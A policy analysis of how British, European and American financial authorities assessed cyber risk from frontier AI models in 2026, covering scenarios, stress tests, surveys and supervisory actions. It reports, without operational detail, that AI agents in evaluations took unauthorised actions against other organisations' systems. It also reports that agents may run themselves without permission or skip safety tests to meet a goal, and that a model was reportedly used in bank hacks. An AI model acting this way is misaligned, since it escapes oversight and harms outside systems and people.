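| The strongest model fails in 50 realistic attempts | Success rate is probably below 6% | $4–12 million |

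Of these, only the review of controls makes the bank safer by itself, but it still leaves the highest estimate at ten times the lowest. The test with a public model raises the lowest estimate, because a stronger model should do at least as well. Only the test with the strongest model reduces the highest estimate without any repairs. The 6% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that they resemble real attacks, with a security team trying to stop them.

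These are the bank's own losses. A central bank should also count the harm to other banks and to customers who cannot make payments.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Suppose a large security programme costs the bank $10 million a year and halves the success rate. It would prevent expected losses of $2 million a year at the low estimate and $20 million at the high one. The programme pays for itself only if the success rate is above 10%, and the supervisor cannot tell whether it is.

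If the 2% and 20% rates are equally likely, the programme prevents $11 million of losses on average, for a net gain of $1 million. With a perfect test, the bank would buy the programme only when the rate is 20%, gaining $10 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $5 million on average. The test would therefore be worth up to $4 million, which gives some idea of what a bank loses when it cannot try the model. But if the true rate is 20%, each month spent waiting for the test costs the bank about $1.7 million in losses that the programme would have prevented.

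Cheaper measures are easier to justify. If spending $500,000 on a software inventory and faster patching cuts the success rate of attacks by a quarter, it prevents between $1 million and $10 million of a bank's expected losses. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost, so the supervisor can require these measures before anyone has tested the model.

A false alarm can do harm beyond the money spent on it. Banks may cause outages by patching in a hurry, or move staff away from ordinary fraud, and their boards may take the next warning less seriously. These risks are a reason to begin with measures that would be useful even if the warning proved false. Most of what the Reserve Bank asked for in April was of this kind, so it was right to act within three weeks of the announcement, on very little evidence. The reported bar on Mythos is harder to defend as a lasting policy, because it would have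 put banks at a greater disadvantage once Anthropic opened the programme to India.

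## Scenarios, stress tests and risk ratings

Banks can estimate mortgage defaults from decades of repayments, but authorities have no such record for AI-assisted attacks on a whole financial system, because there has never been one. Instead, they write scenarios, run exercises with banks, ask people in the markets what worries them, and sum up their judgement in a rating. These methods do not produce a reliable probability, but they can reveal weaknesses, which a bank can repair without knowing how likely anyone is to exploit them.

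### The European Systemic Risk Board's three scenarios

The scenarios that the ESRB published in July 2026 are stories of about a page each, with different attackers and motives.

| Scenario | Attackers and aim | Targets | Route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion of trust | Organised criminals and state-linked groups, for money | Smaller banks, other financial firms, crypto companies | Theft, fraudulent transfers and ransomware | One bank fails, some crypto companies go bankrupt, customers move to larger banks |
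| Espionage | Intelligence services of highly capable states, for long-term advantage | Large EU banks, central banks and supervisors | Hidden access to many systems | Services continue, but EU banks lose secrets and then business |
| Coordinated disruption | A state with second-tier cyber capabilities, to damage the system and public confidence | Payment, clearing and settlement systems, systemically important institutions | Simultaneous attacks and a disinformation campaign | Severe damage to the whole system |

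In the erosion scenario, most banks lose little to the attackers themselves, and the larger harm comes from how others react. Customers of small banks move their savings to large ones as a precaution, rating agencies downgrade the small banks, and investors charge them more for funding. Large EU banks receive much of the money, so the banking system does not run short of funds, but it becomes more dependent on a few big institutions.

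In the espionage scenario, intruders have footholds in most large banks and financial authorities within three months. The banks notice odd behaviour in their systems but mostly dismiss it as noise. The ECB and several national central banks see more sophisticated attacks but still believe they have kept the intruders out. Foreign competitors then use the stolen information in tenders and negotiations. A supervisor who judged the risk by counting outages would see a healthy system throughout, because a year without outages can reflect undetected spying as well as good defences. The ESRB notes elsewhere in its paper that attackers could also use such hidden access to prepare a large-scale disruption.

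The disruption scenario is the only one of the three that follows the whole path from software flaws to a systemic event. A hostile state obtains a working frontier model. Western intelligence learns of this but expects attacks on defence, energy and water companies. The state instead breaks into payment and settlement systems. When it can no longer hide its use of the model, it attacks early, hoping it has enough access. It also spreads false information and leaks the model to criminals and activists, who launch their own attacks. The backup arrangements cannot cope with so many failures at once.

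The ESRB attaches no probability to its scenarios and says they are neither exhaustive nor a prediction of how events would escalate. A detailed scenario tends to seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. The disruption scenario happens only if a state gets hold of a model, intelligence agencies misjudge the state's plans, defenders miss the worst intrusions and backups fail. However, a systemic attack could happen in many other ways, so a low probability for this scenario would not imply a low probability for all such attacks.

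The scenarios are also pessimistic about defence. In all three, EU institutions lack proper access to frontier models, although European banks could at least use the public ones by the time the paper came out. The ESRB could have written two versions of each scenario, one in which defenders had good models and one in which they didn't. Comparing the outcomes would have given authorities some idea of how much access helps.

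### From "elevated" to "severe"

The ESRB's General Board, on which the EU's central bank governors sit, rates systemic cyber risk in its quarterly risk assessments. It rated the risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, and published its formal warning on 9 July. Malta's financial regulator published the announcement as *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (MFSA, 2026).

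"Severe" is higher on the scale than "elevated", but the announcement does not define either word or link it to a probability or an amount of money. The change from March to June could therefore mean that the risk had grown by a tenth or tenfold.

A one-word rating also combines how likely an event is with how much damage it would do. Suppose one kind of attack has a 1% chance each year and would cost €100 billion, while another has a 10% chance and would cost €10 billion. Both have an expected cost of €1 billion a year and might get the same rating. But authorities would prepare for the rarer attack mainly with emergency lending and crisis plans, and for the more frequent one mainly with better routine defences.

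Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the two ratings. The ESRB had little data on how attackers were using such models, so it was most likely reacting to what the models could do. That was a reasonable basis for raising the rating. Deciding when to lower it will be harder, because any official who argues for a lower rating risks being blamed if an attack follows. The Board could make this easier by saying in advance what would lead it to lower the rating, such as banks installing critical patches much faster.

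Ratings from different authorities are not comparable. The EU's insurance authority uses its own scale for its own sector, so readers cannot tell whether its "high" rating for digitalisation and cyber risk indicates more or less risk than the ESRB's "severe".

### Cyber stress tests

In an ordinary stress test, authorities estimate how much capital banks would lose in a scenario such as a deep recession. In a cyber stress test, they usually assume that an attack has succeeded and examine how quickly firms could recover and who would suffer in the meantime. They therefore don't have to estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, which they know least about.

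In 2024, the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would respond to and recover from a cyberattack. In its scenario, the attack got past all preventive measures and damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks described how they would respond, and 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery test. The ECB found that the banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. The test examined each bank's recovery separately, so it could show little about what would happen if dozens of banks needed the same suppliers and specialists in the same week.

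The British tests examine connections between firms more closely. In 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, firms modelled an attack that corrupted data in a retail payment scheme. Corrupted data can be worse than an outage, because a bank that restarts quickly may send thousands of wrong payments. The Bank concluded that, besides finding another way to deliver missing payments, firms should plan to limit the harm from them, for instance by giving customers credit.

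In 2024, the Bank of England tested wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. One of the main findings was that banks that disconnect from a payment system for fear of infection also stop their own payments, and if many banks do this, they can cause the disruption they feared. The Bank wants firms to understand the effects of disconnection well enough to keep the safer links open. The test also led the Financial Conduct Authority to clarify how its principle of treating customers fairly applies when a bank prioritises the payments that matter most for stability.

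The Bank launched its next test in April 2026, with a scenario in which a cloud company and other suppliers fail. Systemically important firms take part voluntarily and in rotation, and companies that the Bank does not regulate can join as observers and advisers. The Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027, more than a year after Mythos Preview appeared.

Many of this test's lessons should apply to AI-driven attacks, although it was not designed to test them. A bank that loses its cloud provider has to keep making payments whether an attacker or a faulty update caused the outage. The lessons will be less useful if the attacker is still inside the network and attacks again after the first repairs, or if one flaw disables several suppliers that were meant to replace each other.

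Banks can already rehearse attacks that use AI. The Bank of England and the industry jointly chair the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, whose AI taskforce published two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. Breeden (2026) says in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the scenarios are meant to support firms' own testing and preparation. They date from 2025, so they may understate what attackers can do now.

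British regulators also have specialists attack banks' real systems, whereas American regulators concentrate on "tabletop" exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack. The British live tests of 2025 again found gaps in basic defences, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. Live tests produce evidence that a stress test cannot, because the attackers have to find their own way in. Regulators could directly measure how much AI adds to the danger for a bank by giving some teams of specialists a frontier model and comparing their results with those of teams without one.

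### Impact tolerance and missing payments

An impact tolerance is the longest time a service can be disrupted before the harm becomes unacceptable. Firms and authorities set it by considering the people who depend on the service, regardless of how fast the computers can restart. If customers can manage without a payroll service for 24 hours and the bank needs 36 hours to restore it, the bank has to speed up its recovery or find another way to pay wages during the last 12 hours.

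British firms set tolerances for their own important services. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a tolerance for payments and settlement across the system, and revised it after the 2022 test.

An invented example shows why payments need a limit for the whole system. A bank owes £10 billion today, expects to receive £8 billion and holds £3 billion in ready funds. On a normal day, that leaves it £1 billion to spare. Then an attack disables several other banks.

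| Share of incoming payments that fail to arrive | Money available | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None | £11 billion | £1 billion to spare |
| 12.5% | £10 billion | Just enough |
| 25% | £9 billion | £1 billion short |
| 50% | £7 billion | £3 billion short |

If half of the incoming payments fail to arrive, the bank is £3 billion short, although nobody attacked it and it has made no loss.

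The shortage can spread further, even to a bank that never dealt with any of the banks the attackers hit. If the first bank shares out its £7 billion in proportion to what it owes, each creditor gets 70% of what it is due. Suppose one creditor is a smaller bank that holds £1 billion, owes £6 billion, and expects £5 billion from the first bank and £1 billion from others. It receives only £3.5 billion from the first bank, so even with the £1 billion from others and its own funds, it has £5.5 billion and is £0.5 billion short.

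The missing money will probably arrive once the disabled banks recover, so the first bank needs only a short loan. The central bank can provide one if the first bank has suitable assets to pledge and the lending system still works, or the first bank's creditors could agree to wait a day. They are more likely to wait if they know the delay is technical, which is one reason the Bank of England stressed communication across the industry in its 2022 findings.

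Harm of this kind jumps when an outage delays payments past their deadline, rather than growing steadily with the outage's length. If the deadline is 5 p.m., the first bank has no problem if the missing payments arrive at 4 p.m., but it has failed to pay £3 billion on time if they arrive at 6 p.m. A time limit therefore suits payments well, but a separate limit for each incident may be too lenient if AI makes attacks more frequent. A payment service that fails for four hours on three days in a week would meet a six-hour tolerance every time, but the public might still lose confidence in it.

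### What market participants worry about

Twice a year, the Bank of England asks risk managers and treasurers at banks, insurers, funds and large companies what could threaten the British financial system. Its *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) report answers from 57 firms, 66% of those invited, collected between 19 January and 16 February. Each firm listed the five risks that would have the greatest impact if they occurred. Cyberattacks were on 82% of the lists, second to geopolitical risk at 95%. AI was on 32%, up from 20% six months earlier and none in late 2022.

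This rise is poor evidence of growing fear of AI-assisted attacks. The firms answered weeks before the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the Bank singles out overpriced AI shares and job losses among the firms' concerns about AI. Respondents answered in their own words, and the Bank put each answer into one of 26 categories. An answer such as "cyberattacks using AI" would therefore have counted towards cyberattacks or AI, but not both.

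The Federal Reserve's survey is much smaller. Insurance Business reports that New York Fed staff questioned about 20 market contacts for the spring 2026 stability report, and that half named AI as a risk, up from 30% the previous autumn. That is an increase from about six people to about ten. The contacts linked AI to high share prices, borrowing for data centres and, increasingly, cyberattacks, but more of them named geopolitical tension and an oil shock than AI.

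These percentages measure how many respondents are concerned about a risk, not how likely it is. Suppose 50 firms all think that a cyberattack has a 2% chance of causing a crisis next year, and that the crisis would be disastrous. All 50 list it, so the survey result is 100%. If they later double their estimate to 4%, the result is still 100%. A risk can also drop off the lists without becoming smaller, because each firm can list only five risks and may replace it with a new one.

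The Bank also asks firms which of the listed risks are most likely to occur. Cyberattacks were in the top three for 56% of firms, but this too is a ranking without probabilities. The Bank comes closest to measuring probability when it asks how likely a high-impact event of any kind is within a year. In early 2026, 23% of firms answered "high" and none "very high". In late 2022, 62% had given one of those two answers. Britain had no systemic crisis in 2023, but one calm year does not prove those firms wrong, especially as nobody had defined "high".

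Respondents also read the same news, so 50 similar answers may reflect one widely read story. And they spend little time on the survey, since the Bank of England (2025) questionnaire has ten questions and should take no more than ten minutes.

Concern is still worth measuring because it affects what people do. In the erosion scenario, fear of an attack is enough to make customers leave small banks. But in early 2026, 93% of firms in the British survey were very or fairly confident in the stability of the financial system, so most of those that listed cyberattacks did not expect one to bring it down.

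### The debate on AI-specific stress tests

The British Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be ready for market shocks caused by AI. It did so in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic had reason to worry about Mythos Preview. The law firm HFW's *AI in financial services* points out that the committee cannot impose legal obligations.

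The Treasury, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority all replied, and the committee published their answers on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Sarah Breeden had written the Bank's letter on 1 April, six days before Anthropic's announcement. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI but did not promise a separate one. She described three pieces of work:

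- an analysis of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, for use in the Bank's existing stress tests
- AI scenarios for cyber and operational tests, with no date given
- simulations, with foreign authorities, of how trading agents might herd

The committee gave the Bank some credit for this. Insurance Journal reports that the committee was more critical of the Treasury, which had not committed to bringing large AI and cloud companies under direct oversight by the end of 2026.

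In October, the Bank of England was considering AI turmoil as one option for its next system-wide exercise, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank has used this method only twice. The current exercise, which should end in 2027, examines how a severe global recession would affect private markets. It already includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI development, but the Bank designed it before its concerns about AI widened.

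A system-wide exercise can find problems that tests of individual firms miss. Suppose ten funds would each respond to a shock by selling £5 billion of government bonds, and dealers can buy only £20 billion in total. Each fund's plan looks sensible on its own, but together the funds would try to sell £50 billion. A test that covered all ten would reveal the shortfall in dealers' capacity, whether or not AI agents did the selling.

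Evidence also suggests that banks will not do enough testing unless they are required to. The consultancy KPMG (2026) found that more than nine in ten banking executives thought their banks could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, but more than a quarter had not tested for one. At least 15% must therefore have been confident without any test. KPMG sells advice on such matters, but its figures fit supervisors' findings that banks' plans look stronger than their basic defences.

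The best argument against a separate AI test is that it could be out of date before it ends. The Bank's cloud test takes more than a year from launch to published findings, while OpenAI went from a model that never solved Zero Energy to one that always did in about four months. The Bank could avoid much of this problem by specifying the damage instead of the model. For example, the scenario could have 20 banks lose the same software on one morning, wait three days for a patch and then suffer a second break-in. Banks that could keep payments going through such a week would be better prepared for any attacker, including one using a newer model. Herding by trading agents would need a different scenario, because it could start while every bank's systems were working normally.

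## Assessments by the Bank of England, the European authorities and the Federal Reserve

The force of an official assessment depends on the powers of the body that makes it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can tell British regulators to act, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can only warn and recommend, and the European Central Bank (ECB) can give orders to the largest euro-area banks. In the United States, several agencies supervise banks, and a council of regulators monitors the financial system as a whole.

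### Britain's first reactions

The Financial Policy Committee has twelve voting members: six Bank of England officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and five outside experts. A Treasury official attends without a vote. The committee sets some requirements for banks itself, such as the extra capital they build up in normal times. The financial regulators must follow its recommendations or explain why they won't.

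Eleven days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee reviewed the evidence on AI. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee found little sign that financial firms were using advanced AI in ways that would create systemic risk. Firms kept advanced AI out of core decisions such as lending and trading, largely because they could not predict or explain its behaviour well enough. The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly. This was a fair assessment of firms' own use of AI.

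In April, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). In a joint statement of 15 May on the FCA website, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury said frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and worked faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost.

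That was true of some tasks. In one reverse-engineering test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to do work that takes a human expert about 12 hours. Nobody had yet shown the same for a complete attack on a well-defended company.

In the statement, the three authorities asked boards to learn enough about frontier AI to guide spending, especially on old systems that suppliers no longer support. They asked firms to fix flaws faster, with automation where appropriate, and to prepare for large numbers of flaws in other companies' software, including free software. They also wanted firms to check that they had suitable insurance and to consider AI-based defences, since people may react too slowly to an automated attack.

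According to a footnote, the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a signal of how the FCA will apply existing ones. The difference between new and existing expectations can be small in practice, because British rules on operational resilience set the result and leave the method to the firm. Suppose a bank has to restore card payments within 24 hours, and its staff need 20 hours to clean the 50 servers that an attacker would typically reach. If a faster attacker reaches 100 servers before anyone notices, the same staff need 40 hours, and the bank breaks the 24-hour rule even though the rule has not changed.

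### The July report

The judgement in the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was much firmer than the one in March. The committee concluded that progress in frontier AI since December had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational vulnerabilities.

Besides AISI's tests, it used figures from METR, an independent research organisation that measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. METR estimated that the newest models succeeded half the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 hours. METR had also shortened its estimate of how quickly this length doubles, from about seven months to about four, which raises the implied growth over a year from roughly threefold to eightfold.

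The committee also cited technology companies that had searched their own software. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported 26 vulnerabilities in its May update, compared with fewer than five in a normal month. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, about 20 times its usual number. Aldasoro and colleagues found only a sixfold rise in Firefox's security fixes, so such multiples depend heavily on what is counted and which months are compared.

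Anthropic's figures suggest that repairing flaws is a bottleneck. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and the company had disclosed 1,596 of them, or 7%, to the software's maintainers. Some of the others are probably false alarms, but another model could find the genuine ones before anyone repairs them.

The committee cautioned that AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the models' success did not prove that they could reliably attack a well-defended bank. METR had also found that AI agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly run themselves without permission, but not robustly. The committee nevertheless advised firms not to assume that these limits would last. In December, two OpenAI models took over a much better protected network in AISI's tests, though still without a security team trying to stop them.

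The committee thinks that whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how much more the models improve, how soon attackers get them and how quickly firms learn to repair flaws. It described three possible outcomes, which it called indicative.

| Outcome | Models and attackers | Unrepaired flaws | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Attacking ability does not improve rapidly, and access spreads slowly | Roughly stable | Constant patching and reliance on a few AI suppliers |
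| Middle case | Models improve but cannot reliably attack well-defended targets alone | Under control at large firms, less so elsewhere | Failure of a shared supplier, software component, or telecoms or energy company |
| Worst case | Models improve fast and attackers soon have them | Sharp increase | Attacks on many firms through the same flaws |

The committee expects much more patching in every case, so the risk of outages rises even if defenders stay ahead. Suppose a bank learns of 100 serious flaws a month and repairs them all, and one repair in 100 causes an outage. If the number of flaws doubles and the bank keeps up, it will average two outages a month instead of one. If it can repair only 150 flaws a month, it will average 1.5 outages and look more reliable to its customers than a bank that keeps up. But it will also become much easier to attack, because 50 more flaws will stay open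 every month, making 600 after a year.

Unlike the ESRB's scenarios, these outcomes include a case in which the defence works, which makes them more useful for planning in that respect. But they are vaguer, and a bank could not rehearse "uneven resilience" the way it could rehearse a particular attack.

The Bank of England told firms not to treat frontier AI as a minor extension of an old threat, and to plan for heavy patching over the long term. It also began to ask whether firms' ability to recover was still good enough. For the most critical systems, it considered a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank reinstalls everything on empty machines, away from its infected network. Another option was a stand-in facility to provide a minimum level of service while the main system was down. Either could be expensive, but a bank with neither may have to choose between staying offline and restarting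 with the intruder still in its network.

The committee had a different concern about small firms, which often have simpler systems and buy most of their software but have fewer specialists to install suppliers' fixes. It thought this might strengthen the case for shared defences, and welcomed plans by the British intelligence agency GCHQ for a national system using advanced AI.

UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, concluded from the report that the types of risk had not changed, only the speed and scale at which firms had to manage them. This is broadly right but understates how hard the change is. A bank that has to make repairs five times as fast may need different software and contracts, as well as staff who work harder.

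### From July to November

In the autumn the FCA reviewed the preparations of several firms and warned that frontier models might expose weaknesses in their existing arrangements, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*. In September it said that frontier AI was already "exposing existing cyber- and operational resilience weaknesses", as quoted by Pinsent Masons. Unlike AISI's tests, such reviews examine real firms, but a review of a few firms does not show how common the weaknesses are.

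The committee met again on 19 November and judged that cyber and operational risks were becoming a more prominent threat to financial stability. The Bank of England attributed this mainly to the growing sophistication of AI agents and open-weight models.

The committee's view of open-weight models clearly changed between July and November. In July it called them an important issue for the medium term. It noted that they might trail the best closed models by only four to eight months, and that they could become dangerous before they caught up. A criminal may prefer a model that is 80% as good and costs a tenth as much. By November the committee was concerned about how rapidly open-weight models were developing. They could cost less to run than closed models, and users could more easily remove their safeguards.

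The committee gave more weight than in its July analysis to the danger that an agent may act against the intentions of its developer or user. For example, an agent told to install a bank's security patches as quickly as possible might skip the tests that prevent a patch from breaking the payment system. The committee said recent incidents had shown how difficult it was to control single agents and groups of agents. According to Martin, models under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had by then taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems.

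The committee saw outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as further evidence of how problems at one provider can affect many firms. The outages provide little evidence about AI-assisted attacks, but they support the middle case of the July report, in which the harm comes through a shared supplier.

The committee also recognised that banks need the same skilled people and the same managers' attention to repair flaws, prepare for recovery, and replace encryption that future quantum computers could break. A bank that does all three at once may do each badly. The committee called for significant and sustained investment, but did not say which task should come first if a bank could not manage them all.

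On the day of the meeting, the Bank and the FCA proposed expectations for how firms and market infrastructures manage cyber risk. In its November stability report, the Bank also announced that it would include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A separate exercise will examine how the authorities would coordinate if several cyber incidents happened at once.

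Throughout this period the committee left the countercyclical capital buffer, which banks can draw on in a downturn, at 2%. This is consistent with its warnings, because capital can cover the losses from an attack, but restarting a payment system requires clean backups and people who know how to use them.

### The European warning and its legal force

The ESRB called frontier models a source of systemic risk, which went further than the Bank of England's assessment and came earlier. Its warning, dated 25 June and published in July, also describes a "paradigm shift" in cybersecurity, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

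The EU regulation that created the ESRB in 2010 allows it to issue warnings and recommendations. The authorities concerned must act on a recommendation or justify not doing so, but they could ignore a warning without giving a reason. A warning also does not bind banks or give anyone new powers over AI developers.

The warning still has some weight. The ESRB needs two-thirds of the votes cast to make a warning public, and its voting members include the governors of all the EU's national central banks, so many of the people who would have to act on the warning had a say in it. A supervisor can also cite it when a bank asks why it should spend more on security, and an authority that did nothing would struggle to defend its inaction after an attack.

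A recommendation would have forced authorities to respond, but the ESRB would have had to decide what to ask of them while it had little data on how attackers were using the models. A quick warning was probably the better choice, provided other authorities turned it into specific demands.

The ESRB asked public and private operators of payment and settlement systems to review their security, and asked their overseers to make sure the systems were adequately protected. The operators include the euro area's central banks, which run the TARGET payment services. These central banks also have to judge the safety of those services, which creates a conflict of interest when a frank report would embarrass them.

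The ESRB (2026) was also concerned that some financial institutions have far fewer resources than others, and that the weaker ones could damage trust in the whole system because they are connected to the rest. It considered the concentration of AI development outside the EU a further risk. The Bank of England put less emphasis on foreign control in July, although British banks also depend on American developers.

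The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities supported the warning and said they were working with national supervisors to clarify what firms should do under the existing rules. This work matters for firms the ECB does not supervise, such as insurers and funds.

### The ECB's letter and the action plans

The ECB supervises the largest euro-area banks through joint teams of its own staff and national supervisors. It had been asking banks about the new threat since the spring, and in July it wrote to their chief executives. Banks are free to disagree with the letter, but it had more practical force than the ESRB's warning because the ECB can order changes and require more capital if it finds that a bank manages its risks poorly.

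Each bank had to send its supervisory team an action plan by 31 October, setting out specific measures, the people responsible, the money and staff available, and the completion dates. The ECB also told banks to build on their existing cyber strategies.

The supervisory teams will discuss the plans with the banks and monitor their progress. The ECB will also compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. This comparison could reveal problems that aren't visible in any single plan. Suppose 60 banks each plan to move their most important services to a backup cloud company if their main one fails, and 45 name the same backup. Each supervisory team would see a sensible precaution, but the backup company might have the capacity to serve only ten banks.

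The ECB does not appear to have published any findings from the plans by early December, about five weeks after the deadline. The plans should eventually provide better evidence than a survey, because supervisors can check them against what they know about each bank. Until then, the best public evidence on euro-area banks is the ECB's latest annual review, which found weaknesses in cybersecurity and IT at 92% of lenders and so gives reason to doubt that good plans alone will be enough.

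To get the plans, the ECB postponed the deadline for its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. This presumably spared the same bank staff from having to write the plan and fill in the questionnaire at the same time. But the ECB will now have to wait five more months for the answers, which make it easier to spot changes from year to year.

European supervisors became more worried during the autumn. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, and feared that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had thought. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage within six months. These are unnamed people's impressions, so they are better evidence of how worried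 supervisors and bankers were than of how great the danger is.

In November the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* included Wendelborn's argument that AI could favour attackers. The same month, Cornelia Holthausen, an ECB official, warned that rapid technological advances posed multiple risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026). Her warning was broader than the July letter, which dealt only with cyber threats.

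### The American response

The United States reacted first, with the meeting of bank chiefs at the Treasury on the day of Anthropic's announcement. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve published no analysis that outsiders could check, and their concern became public through press reports.

In the first days of a threat, a private meeting lets officials discuss flaws that are still unrepaired, which they could not do in a public statement, and a chief executive can order urgent work the same afternoon. But nearly all of the more than 4,000 banks in the United States were absent. Many of the smaller ones buy their main banking software from the same few suppliers, so together they could matter to the financial system even though none of them does alone.

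The Federal Reserve supervises many of these banks together with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, leads this work at the Federal Reserve. Anand and colleagues report that by October, three top regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. The regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, relied on AI agents for cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

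These questions are useful for assessing the AI that banks use, but less so for judging attacks from outside. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent, together with Anthropic's Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks. Banning Chinese models at those banks would not have kept the attacker out.

The Federal Reserve's spring stability report provides some public evidence, including a small survey of market contacts. The survey is not an official finding that frontier AI is a systemic risk, and it cannot replace an assessment of how an attack would affect American payments.

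The Financial Stability Oversight Council would be the natural body to assess the risk to the whole US financial system. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to identify threats that no single regulator would see. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its voting members include the heads of the main financial regulators. In December 2025 it announced a working group on AI to look for ways the technology could make the financial system more resilient, as well as for risks.

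The council has more formal power than the ESRB. It can recommend stricter standards for a financial activity, and the responsible regulator must then adopt them or explain in writing why it has not. It can also place a large financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. But the law limits this power to companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets related to financial activities. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI, so the council could not place them under this supervision even if every large bank depended on their models.

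The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets American bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks, including some technology suppliers. The law may cover a cloud company that processes a bank's payments, but an AI developer is not performing a service for the bank when an attacker uses the developer's model against it.

### How the three assessments compare

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
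|---|---|---|---|
| Public judgement | Cyber and operational risks are a more prominent threat to stability | Frontier models are a source of systemic risks | Officials warned large banks in private |
| What firms had to do | Strengthen defences under existing rules | The largest euro-area banks had to submit action plans | Answer supervisors' questions |
| Published evidence | Tests, company data and possible outcomes, with their limits | Tests and scenarios, with little data on real use | Mainly a survey of market contacts |
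| Main hold over AI developers | Voluntary cooperation with AISI | The AI Act, which the European Commission enforces | Export controls |

The European wording is the most severe, partly because the ESRB was issuing a warning about one danger. The Financial Policy Committee had to weigh AI-assisted attacks alongside war in the Middle East, government debt and falling share prices, and a threat usually sounds less alarming in a list. Because the documents differ in scope and neither gives a probability, the difference between "a source of systemic risks" and "a more prominent threat" is weak evidence of how likely each authority thinks a crisis is.

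The Bank of England has been the most open about its evidence. Its July report shows which tests it relied on, what they left out, and which conditions would lead to a better or worse outcome. Readers can therefore tell whether new evidence should change the Bank's judgement.

American officials may well know more than they have published. They have easy access to the leading developers, and JPMorgan Chase was among the first to use Mythos Preview. But outsiders cannot judge unpublished evidence, and the speed of the April meeting does not make up for its absence.

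The three also see AI developers differently. Britain treats them as partners because AISI needs their cooperation to test the newest models. The ESRB sees dependence on foreign developers as part of the danger. The American government works closely with the developers but can also restrain them, as it did with its export directive in June.

### Whether existing rules are enough

Crisanto and colleagues, writing for the BIS, found that authorities were mostly speeding up existing practice rather than writing new rules for AI. The record in Britain and Europe largely supports this. The British statement of May explicitly set no new expectations, the ECB asked banks to build on their existing strategies, and the EU's three sectoral authorities referred to compliance with the existing framework. American supervisors have used their ordinary power to question banks.

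The British proposals of 19 November are a partial exception, since they would set new expectations for firms. But the Bank had planned the consultation by July, and it covers cyber risk in general, so a bank would have to meet the same standard whether or not an attacker used a frontier model.

This approach makes sense for defence against outside attacks. A rule that required banks to patch within a day "if the attacker uses AI" would be useless, because a bank seldom knows what the attacker used. A general rule also lasts longer than one written around Mythos Preview, which its developer replaced within months. The case for general rules is weaker for AI agents that make payments or trade. Breeden questioned rules built around human decisions in her June speech, and said central banks had to make sure that "the next technology surprise" does not become a test of financial stability.

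Critics object that rules for banks leave out AI developers. Rodríguez Fernández noted that no banking regulator directly supervises these companies. Two weeks after the announcement, a commentary from the Singaporean university NTU (2026) argued that the next gap might lie outside the authorities' frameworks for the responsible use of AI in finance.

The Bank of England's own July report lends support to the critics. It acknowledges that how quickly people find, disclose and repair flaws also depends on AI developers, software companies and the volunteers who maintain free software. Most of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found by late May were still undisclosed, and instructing banks could not have changed that.

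Britain's Treasury has been slow to use its powers to designate critical third parties. Meg Hillier, who chairs the parliamentary Treasury Committee, complained in April that these powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to Insurance Journal. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, expected the first decisions before the end of the year. In November the Financial Policy Committee was still urging the authorities to put the regime into operation.

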